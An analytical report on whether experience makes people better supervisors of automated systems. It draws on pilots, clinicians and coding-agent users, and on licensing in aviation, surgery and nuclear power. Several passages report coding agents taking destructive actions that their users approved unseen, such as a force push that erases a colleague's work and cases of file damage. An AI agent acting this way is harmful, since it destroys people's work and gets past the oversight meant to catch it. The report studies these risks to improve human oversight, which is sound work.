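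Radiologists who made smaller errors without AI still generally made smaller errors with it. Whoever grants permission cares mainly about the quality of the final work, so a direct test of task skill can be informative even if it doesn't predict how much the AI will help.

These results are compatible with the mammography experiment. A radiologist who is good at rejecting wrong suggestions can still gain no more on average than a colleague, because most suggestions may not need rejecting. The 2024 result therefore doesn't show that experience is useless when the system fails.

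### Knowing that a system can fail

A natural remedy for automation bias is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. Skitka tested this with 80 students, who performed simulated flight tasks such as watching gauges and marking points on a route. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always accurate.

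Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors well. The students relied on it even though they underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 81% on average when it was actually 94%. They also gave more correct responses overall than the students without it (88.7 out of 100, compared with 83.7), so taking the aid away would have prevented some errors but caused more elsewhere.

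In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in cockpits with modern electronic displays, where the automation failed or gave a false cue at certain points. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine when the alert system falsely announced that it was on fire, although the researchers had reminded them during preparation that five other indicators of a fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

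The pilots' own answers contradict the defense that a real engine fire is an emergency in which hesitating is dangerous. They had task skill, supervisory practice from their daily work, and the relevant failure knowledge fresh in their minds. The experiment had no beginners for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the pilots' experience reduced their errors at all. But it is strong evidence against relying on a written test, because these pilots answered correctly on paper but made the wrong decision in the simulator.

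Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers also tried to create accountability through their instructions, but this made no significant difference. This sense of accountability may therefore be easier to look for in a candidate than to produce with a rule, although the correlation doesn't show that it caused the better performance.

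Equipment can matter as much as the person using it. Aviation Today describes another experiment in which 25% of crews with a traditional paper checklist shut down an engine, compared with 75% of those with an automated checklist. A gap that large among professional pilots would be hard to close by choosing crews more carefully.

### Clinicians who doubt or study the AI

Recent medical studies have found the same gap between judgment and action. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a group of mostly nurses judged AI recommendations for short written cases. On average, they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones, so some of them apparently sensed a problem and went ahead anyway.

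That study contrasts its result with an earlier experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI. The dermatologists classified images in their own specialty, while the nurses assessed a range of primary care cases. Skill at the task may explain the difference, but so may the type of task, since a specialist can compare an image directly with the AI's answer.

Clinicians' confidence isn't a reliable warning sign either. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) compared experienced and inexperienced clinicians who diagnosed autism with and without an AI tool. They reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the tool was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy. The inexperienced clinicians stood to gain the most from the tool, so they are the most likely to want it. Judging by the mammography results, they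 are also among those most exposed when it fails.

A course on how AI fails might do more than a brief warning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, of 44 physicians from medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

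All the physicians were trained and free to ignore the AI. Those given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations altered to include errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

This trial comes closest to testing knowledge of how AI fails, but it doesn't show whether the training helped. Every participant had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done just as badly or much worse. The comparison group also received correct advice on all six cases, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect the loss of good advice on three cases rather than harm from bad advice. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

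Using a system for a long time may teach people less about its failures than one would hope, at least if nobody points them out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. It notes that experts tend to learn more actively than novices and find relevant knowledge faster, but that these advantages don't reliably protect them from common errors of judgment.

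### Pilots' skills after years of automation

Even if task skill makes someone a better supervisor, supervising may weaken that skill because the person no longer practices the task.

In a 1971 study of a simpler version of this problem, aviation researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their physical control of the aircraft held up well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

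Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether this weakens pilots' manual flying skills. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flight time, in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, although only two of them ever practiced with all the relevant aids switched off. But in one hand-flown condition, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets while abandoning a landing and climbing away.

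The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. The pilots could still operate the older navigation radios, but their serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what had to happen next.

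The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally announces such failures.

| What failed | Pilots who noticed something wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 strayed from their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
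| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 set off the warning of an approaching stall |

Almost every pilot noticed each problem, but many didn't take the next step in handling it. All five who didn't check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. During the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practiced such failures in their regular training did no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

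These results matter for supervision because the skills that held up worst are ones a supervisor needs. A supervisor has to know how far the work has got, what should come next and whether a strange reading means that something has failed, but rarely has to move the controls smoothly.

One possible explanation, from Casner and colleagues, is that pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, while those who leave it to run lose them. About every two minutes, they asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. With the flight computer running, 20% of thoughts were about something else, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. If this explanation is right, how someone supervises matters more than how many hours they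 have done it.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before their years with automation, so the researchers inferred the loss of skill from the pilots' reports of thorough early training. Easily distracted pilots might also perform badly without having lost any skill. The sample is also small, though an outside expert told Inside Science that 16 pilots was a reasonable number given how expensive realistic simulator studies are.

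Casner's team recommends that pilots either practice more, in real flights or simulators, or train in active monitoring. Aviation rules already limit how long a pilot can go without flying on instruments, to counter skill loss. The researchers are less sure about monitoring, because people find it hard to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors may lose skills much faster, according to a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study covered four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The tool marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor works. All the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

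The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Chance alone would not easily produce this drop of six percentage points.

This observational study compared two periods without controlling what else changed between them. The centers decided by date which later examinations would use AI, so doctors weren't choosing which patients to examine without it. But the patients in the later period may have differed from those in the earlier one. The centers were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Doctors with less time for each patient are likely to find fewer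 adenomas, whether or not they have lost any skill.

Another figure from the study supports this objection. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it in the earlier period. A tool that helps people find polyps should have raised that rate. Either the skill loss was large enough to outweigh the tool's help, or something else had made adenomas harder to find or less common in the later period.

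The study inferred doctors' skill from their results, so it can't distinguish a lost ability from a changed habit. A doctor used to seeing polyps marked on the screen may still recognize them well but search less actively when the marks are missing. A reminder might correct that habit within a day, while a lost ability would require retraining. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, test all of them without it, and then test them again after a period of unaided practice.

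## How experience affects supervision of software agents

The 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed in August and September 2026 had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. Research on how people supervise these agents is also new, and consists mostly of usage logs, surveys, interviews and small experiments. It suggests that people who understand the task catch more of an agent's mistakes. People who have used an agent for longer give it more freedom, but there is no good evidence that they catch more of its mistakes.

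### How supervision changes with use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working on a message until it stops.

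Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A newcomer checks each action before it runs and so has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are good candidates for a high-autonomy mode, because they already supervise the way that mode requires.

The same data also fit explanations less favorable to experienced users. Anthropic points out that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so new users started with approval prompts and could only reduce them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

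Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). These reasons don't suggest that people were mainly preventing damage. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories don't show how many.

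Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead, because a longer turn gives the user more to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each prompt set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If turns grew in the same way with use of the product, experienced users would interrupt less often per action, once every 133 actions (9% of turns) compared with once every 100 for new users (5% of turns). This is only a possibility, because the two analyses define experience differently, but the published figures don't rule it out.

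The most experienced users in the data are also unusual. Anthropic's comparison, published on 18 February 2026, covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. The group excludes people who gave up on Claude Code early, such as anyone who quit after losing a week's work in their third session.

The logs record what people did but not what harm they prevented. An interruption that saves a database counts the same as one made out of impatience, and a dangerous action that the user overlooked doesn't count. The number of interventions also means little by itself. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

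Anthropic concludes that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than force them to approve every action. This may well be right, and the poor performance of the 1,053 testers who answered permission prompts supports it. But the recommendation gives no reason to believe that a user with 750 sessions is a safer supervisor than one with 50.

### Knowing the task and knowing the tool

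The number of sessions measures practice with one product. Anthropic's analysis of expertise in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions measures something closer to task skill. A model used each transcript to rate the user from novice to expert at that particular task, considering how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user.

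Under this definition, a senior engineer asking their first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

Users with more of this knowledge got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novice sessions met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novice ones and 15% of expert ones still ended in verified success. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

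Occupation made less difference than knowledge of the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. A job title would therefore be a poor way to judge whether someone understands the task. Most of the benefit of understanding the task came from working knowledge rather than mastery.

These results measure success rather than safety. An agent can fix the invoice date and pass every test but overwrite a colleague's work along the way, and the session would still look successful. The ratings are also partly circular, because the model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, and users have more chances to look competent when a session is going well. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value and subject, but that doesn't remove this problem.

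### Reviewing code and approving actions

Most developers have some practice in reviewing code, but supervising an agent differs in what they can see. After an agent finishes, a developer can inspect the diff, which lists the lines that changed, and can reread it, test it or ask a colleague. To answer an approval prompt, the developer has to predict, in the middle of a task, what an action will do, and some of its effects may never appear in the code. If the agent in the invoice example force-pushes and erases a colleague's work, the diff shows only the corrected date.

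The prompt may also lack information that an expert would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation command but runs whatever code is in the script. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of file damage that the paper analyzes. Even experienced programmers can't judge a script they haven't seen, although they might be more likely to open it before approving the command.

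The best evidence that care in reviewing code doesn't carry over to supervising agents is the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which careful code reviewers were hardly less likely than others to approve agents' actions without a close look. But one specific habit did carry over. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without a close look, including reading passwords and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

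Developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely to skip close review. Of the 147 who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents. This adjustment matters because people who use agents more might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

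Wu and colleagues asked about everything at one time, so their survey doesn't establish that learning about incidents makes people careless. Some developers may know of incidents because their own loose approvals caused them. Others may pay less attention to prompts because they watch the agent's output instead, as 57% of all respondents said they did. Still, the result is a reason not to accept "I know these tools can go wrong" as proof that someone will act on that knowledge.

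Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards. The researchers compared the autonomy that people granted in 11 activities, such as testing or planning, with how they approved each type of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, people who granted more autonomy also gave more approvals without close review. Autonomy had no significant relationship with safeguard use in any of the 110 combinations of activity and safeguard. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

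These survey findings rely on people's own accounts of their habits, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is sensible. Wu and colleagues asked how long respondents had been programming, and the largest group had three to five years' experience. But the published results don't compare approval habits by years of programming or by rank, so they don't show whether seniority makes a difference.

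### Who wants to give agents more freedom

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of what developers are willing to accept from AI, includes years of experience. The researchers asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle, then sorted the 1,535 answers into five levels of autonomy. In 74% of the answers, the developer wanted either to do the work or to approve the AI's work before it took effect.

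Developers with more experience using AI tools accepted more autonomy, as did those with a higher tolerance for risk. Years in software did not predict how much autonomy a developer would accept. Organizations should therefore be cautious about treating requests for a high-autonomy mode as a sign of readiness, since the people who ask first may be the ones most comfortable with risk. Some of them may also be the best informed, but an organization can't tell from willingness alone whether someone is well informed or just comfortable with risk.

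Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. But when a task was mentally demanding, developers were more willing to let AI make decisions that would stand unless someone overruled them. This is a problem for supervision because mistakes are often hardest to see in demanding tasks.

Choudhuri and colleagues studied preferences, but in practice developers may follow habit more than principle. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they actually gave their agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while the type of activity explained only 2.1%. A developer who gives an agent a lot of autonomy with documentation will therefore probably do the same with security work. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to each developer's habits.

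### How experienced developers keep control

Observing developers at work can check some of what they report in surveys. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 developers using agents on tasks of their own choice and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience.

Nine of the 13 used an agent to write code within their own field, and all nine carefully reviewed every change. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily review the code, but they still watched what the agent decided and what the program did, and two of them refused to let it install extra packages. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations.

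Familiarity with the task distinguished the careful reviewers from the others better than years of experience did. Two of the nine careful reviewers had only three years' experience, the minimum for the study, while the three who didn't always review had five, six and nine. With so few people this is only a hint, but it agrees with Anthropic's finding that expertise depends on the task rather than the length of a career. It also suggests that permission granted for one project may be a poor predictor of how the same person will supervise an agent on another.

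The developers knew that someone was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 regular users of agents, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years, and heard about a more relaxed routine. They describe four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits and giving standing instructions before the agent starts
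- planning the work with the agent
- watching the agent while it works
- reviewing the result

The developers put most of their effort into planning and reviewing, and rarely watched an agent at work. When they did, they usually skimmed its log. Anthropic, by contrast, describes experienced users as actively monitoring a running agent. The kind of work may explain the difference, since these developers often split a job into small pieces that an agent could finish quickly, which left little to watch. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the same routine could be risky with an agent that works alone for hours.

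One developer found that an agent rarely recovered after being corrected mid-task, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This would count as an interruption in Anthropic's logs, but it may reflect the user's poor preparation more than their alertness.

The developers took shortcuts when reviewing results. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These shortcuts save a lot of time and are usually harmless, but neither would reveal a force push that wasn't in the plan. Developers also checked more closely when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a prototype.

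Neither Huang and colleagues nor Dhanorkar and colleagues set out to compare experienced developers with beginners, so their studies can't show that experience produced these habits. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which observed 19 developers supervising their own agents, also selected people experienced enough to judge the agents' output critically.

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compares core developers, who do much of a project's work, with peripheral developers, using 6,819 agent-written changes that open-source projects accepted. Core developers reviewed the changes more deeply and suggested alternative solutions, while peripheral developers tended to merge changes even when checks were incomplete. The data come from real projects, but they leave out every change that a reviewer rejected, so they can't show which group was better at keeping bad changes out. Core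 developers also know their own projects especially well, and they might be no more careful than anyone else on an unfamiliar one.

### Catching mistakes that nothing flags

An experiment can show whether people catch a mistake, because the researchers know where they put it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect: it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

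One task was to calculate a club member's bill from approved, cancelled and refunded charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing one charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. People who rated their own Python skills more highly did better:

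| Python skill | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% (2 of 12) |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% (18 of 46) |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% (8 of 14) |

The counts are small, based on two silent defects per person. If the beginners had fixed two more defects, their fix rate would have doubled. The overall relationship with experience was only just statistically significant, but it resembles the pattern among radiologists, where the most experienced did much better than beginners and still missed a large share.

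People who frequently handed AI agents long tasks were not detectably better at finding the defects than people who seldom did. This suggests that programming skill is a better predictor of success than experience with agents, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit from that experience.

Using an agent may even leave people with less of the understanding they need to judge its work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave them generic snippets. The agent helped students finish the first task, but those who used it understood the resulting code less well and were no better prepared to extend it by themselves. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. Professionals may lose less because they already know how to program,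 but hours spent accepting an agent's edits are doubtful evidence of growing expertise.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where supervision failed. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, people did more than the compulsory checks, but they tested something specific to the task's requirements in only 40. In 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, in 30 they recognized it, and in 26 they fixed it. Two more people fixed a defect by other means. The largest drop, from 65 to 40, came from people who did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In an activity log, these people would have appeared to be supervising, even though their checks couldn't have found the defect.

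People's confidence did not indicate whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that difference must be time spent fixing the defects they found.

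People improved when they saw evidence of failure. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. A visible failure also seemed to help, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people saw the sequence with a correct task in between, and some tasks were much harder than others, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

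Studies of older, less autonomous assistants give more reason to doubt that experience is enough. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure solution, whatever their background, although they knew that the researchers would assess security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) compared 15 engineers in three groups: those who learned their trade before AI tools were widely available, those who adopted AI in mid-career, and those who had used it throughout their careers. The groups didn't reliably differ in how secure their work was. A sample of 15 is too small to rule out a real difference, but it would probably have revealed a very large one.

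### The missing comparison

No study appears to have given the same agent to operators with different levels of expertise and counted the harmful actions each group let through.

*Looks Fine to Me* compares skill levels, but its defects were mistakes in finished code, and none of the agent's actions could have deleted a database or leaked a password. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each allowed or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent, but the study was designed to compare the four versions of the approval screen they were assigned, not the volunteers themselves. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) examines programming and security experience separately in 159 freelance developers, but they wrote software with Google's Gemini as an assistant or without AI, and did not supervise an agent's actions. The 290 reports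 of file damage describe real harm but don't compare operators by skill.

Without a study of how experience affects supervision, nobody can say how many accidents an experience requirement would prevent, or whether it would prevent any. Researchers can't randomly assign programming experience, but they could recruit people with a wide range of it and separately measure their knowledge of the task, knowledge of how agents fail, and practice with agents. They could then randomly assign each person to manual approval or a high-autonomy mode, on a copy of a real project where damage would have no real consequences. Each person would need to face several dangerous actions among many ordinary ones, because catching a single one could be luck. The researchers would also need to count the legitimate actions that people blocked, since otherwise an operator who refused everything would get a perfect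 score.

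## Setting a qualification for operators

Without a study of how much harm different operators fail to prevent, an organization has to design a qualification partly by analogy. Aviation, surgery and nuclear power put individuals in charge of powerful systems that can hurt other people. In each field, a person needs permission for the particular aircraft, procedure or plant as well as a general professional license.

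### Pilots

US pilots need a type rating, a permission for one type of aircraft, before they can command a large aircraft or a jet. The requirement appears in *§ 61.31 Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It guards against the risk that a competent pilot will assume an unfamiliar aircraft behaves like the last one. Pilots of aircraft with simplified flight controls still need training on the specific model, and an instructor must confirm that they can fly it safely.

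Landing in very poor visibility requires a further authorization. On an instrument landing, the pilot follows radio guidance toward the runway and normally abandons the landing at a set height if the runway is not in sight. Category II and Category III authorizations allow the aircraft to descend lower than usual before the pilot decides whether to land.

The Category III test in the eCFR is a useful model for agent operators because the automation does most of the flying, yet a pilot who could only watch a normal landing would fail. The pilot makes at least two approaches with the automatic landing system and abandons one of them so late that the wheels may touch the runway. With some systems, the automatic steering also disconnects just after the main wheels touch down, and the pilot must take over by hand. The examiner also asks how the pilot would recognize and react to faults.

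Candidates who have not passed this test in the past year must also have flown six instrument approaches in the previous six months, at least three of them without the device that lets the autopilot follow the radio guidance. This requirement makes them practice some manual skills, which is sensible given how poorly airline pilots navigated without their flight computers.

eCFR's *§ 61.13 Issuance of airman certificates, ratings, and authorizations* allows a new Category II pilot to descend only to 150 feet before deciding whether to land, although the test goes down to 100 feet. The limit ends after three landings from such approaches within about six months. An organization could similarly start an operator of AI agents on a copy of a project, then add access to the shared repository after several sessions without trouble.

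The permission also expires. Under the rule reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Duration of a Category Ii and Category Iii Pilot Authorization*, pilots outside airline and charter work hold authorizations that last about six months, and they need a new practical test at least once a year.

Separate rules cover pilots who pass every test and then stop flying. eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience* requires a pilot carrying passengers to have made three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days, handling the controls alone and in the same type of aircraft if it requires a type rating. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* has a similar 90-day rule for airline crews. Flying on instruments requires six approaches in six months, and a pilot who falls short of that standard for more than six months needs a proficiency check.

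These rules don't grade actions, so a pilot can satisfy them with three poor landings, but they do count the relevant actions. Pilots must make night landings before flying passengers at night, and those who use night-vision goggles must practice switching between the goggles and ordinary sight. An equivalent rule for agents might count the times an operator stopped an agent and took over the work, because hours during which an agent ran without trouble would be much weaker evidence about the operator.

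### Surgeons

Each hospital decides which procedures a clinician may perform there, a practice known as privileging. Most hospitals want more than ordinary surgical training for surgery with a robot, which the surgeon controls from a console. *Robotic surgery governance structures*, a review of published guidelines, describes training that starts with online study, moves to a simulator and then to models, animals or cadavers, and ends with operations on patients under an experienced surgeon's supervision.

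Each stage can stop a different kind of unprepared surgeon. The simulator can reveal surgeons who can't control the instruments before any patient is at risk. A supervised operation can reveal those who handle the robot well but make poor decisions when a patient bleeds. Later reviews of complications can catch surgeons whose skills have declined or whom the first assessor judged too leniently.

The standards vary widely. Researchers who collected the policies of 42 US hospitals found that the required number of supervised operations ranged from one to ten and averaged about three. Most hospitals also required surgeons to perform a minimum number of robotic operations to keep the privilege, ranging from one to 15 a year. Only 11 of the 42 limited the gap between operations, and few policies described continuing checks of performance or patients' results.

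Two hospitals' policies illustrate the variation. Deaconess Hospital and Stony Brook Medicine would treat the same surgeon quite differently at renewal:

| Robotic operations in two years | Deaconess | Stony Brook |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Surgeon starts again as a newcomer | Below the minimum of 10 |
| 5 | One supervised operation | Below the minimum of 10 |
| 12 | One supervised operation | Meets the minimum |

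Neither policy is stricter in every respect. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* reports that the Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends 20 to 24 operations a year, a standard that all three surgeons would not meet. Deaconess, however, does not let a colleague's letter vouching for the surgeon make up for too few operations.

Harris, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Training and credentialing in robotic general surgery* that general surgery still has no universally accepted standard for robotic work. They also object to relying on certification by the robot's manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in more surgeons using its product. An AI vendor that certified operators of its own agents would have the same conflict of interest, although it would know the most about how those agents fail. A company could use the vendor's course but test operators itself.

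### Nuclear operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the people who run a reactor's controls, and each license covers a specific plant. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, which includes simulated malfunctions. An operator who moves to another plant needs a new license even if the reactor is similar, because the layout, procedures and safety equipment may differ.

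Here too, operators must keep requalifying after they first pass, with an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination at least every two years. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Those who work fewer must spend at least 40 hours on shift under a licensed operator's direction before returning to full duty.

A qualification test covers only the failures its designers thought to include. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania illustrates the risk. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. Licensed operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission that investigated found serious deficiencies in their training, which had not prepared them for this kind of accident. Each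 new kind of agent accident should therefore be added to the next version of the test.

### Whether tested skill predicts results

A qualification is useful only if people who do better on the test also do less harm afterwards. The best-known evidence comes from weight-loss surgery. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to each submit a typical video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated the skill in each video from 1 to 5, without knowing who was operating. The researchers compared these ratings with results from 10,343 patients, adjusting for the patients' risks.

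| Result | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Further operation needed | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission to hospital | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

People who knew the task judged one video of each surgeon's work, and their ratings separated surgeons whose complication rates differed almost threefold. The gap is more impressive because the surgeons chose their own videos and presumably avoided bad ones.

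But with 20 surgeons, each quarter contains only about five. The highly rated surgeons may also have had more practice or better teams, so the ratings don't prove that technical skill caused the difference. That objection matters more for training than for selection, because a hospital choosing surgeons can use a good predictor without knowing why it works.

Ratings of surgeons' skill in one operation don't easily predict their results in another. Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, also had peers rate 20 surgeons on gastric bypass, but compared the ratings with the surgeons' complication rates in sleeve gastrectomy, a related operation. The rates were 5.7% for the highest-rated surgeons and 5.5% for the lowest-rated, not a meaningful difference.

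Testing surgeons on the sleeve operation itself helped only a little in predicting their patients' outcomes. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, found no correlation between 25 surgeons' ratings and their overall complication rates. But the highest-rated quarter had a lower rate of repeat operations (0.24% compared with 0.92%). The sleeve operation is less demanding than a gastric bypass, so skill probably matters less.

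It also matters which outcome a qualification is meant to predict. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, patients of the best-rated and worst-rated surgeons had lost almost the same amount of weight a year after a gastric bypass. A rating that predicts accidents may not predict long-term success, and an operator who is very productive with agents could still be prone to accidents.

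Results from robotic surgery are mixed. Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024), in *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, studied ten surgeons who remove kidney tumors. A skill score one point higher on a five-point scale was associated with a readmission rate 5.7 percentage points lower. Surgeons with higher scores were also less likely to leave cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. However, they were more likely to cut off the kidney's blood supply for over 30 minutes, possibly because they receive harder cases.

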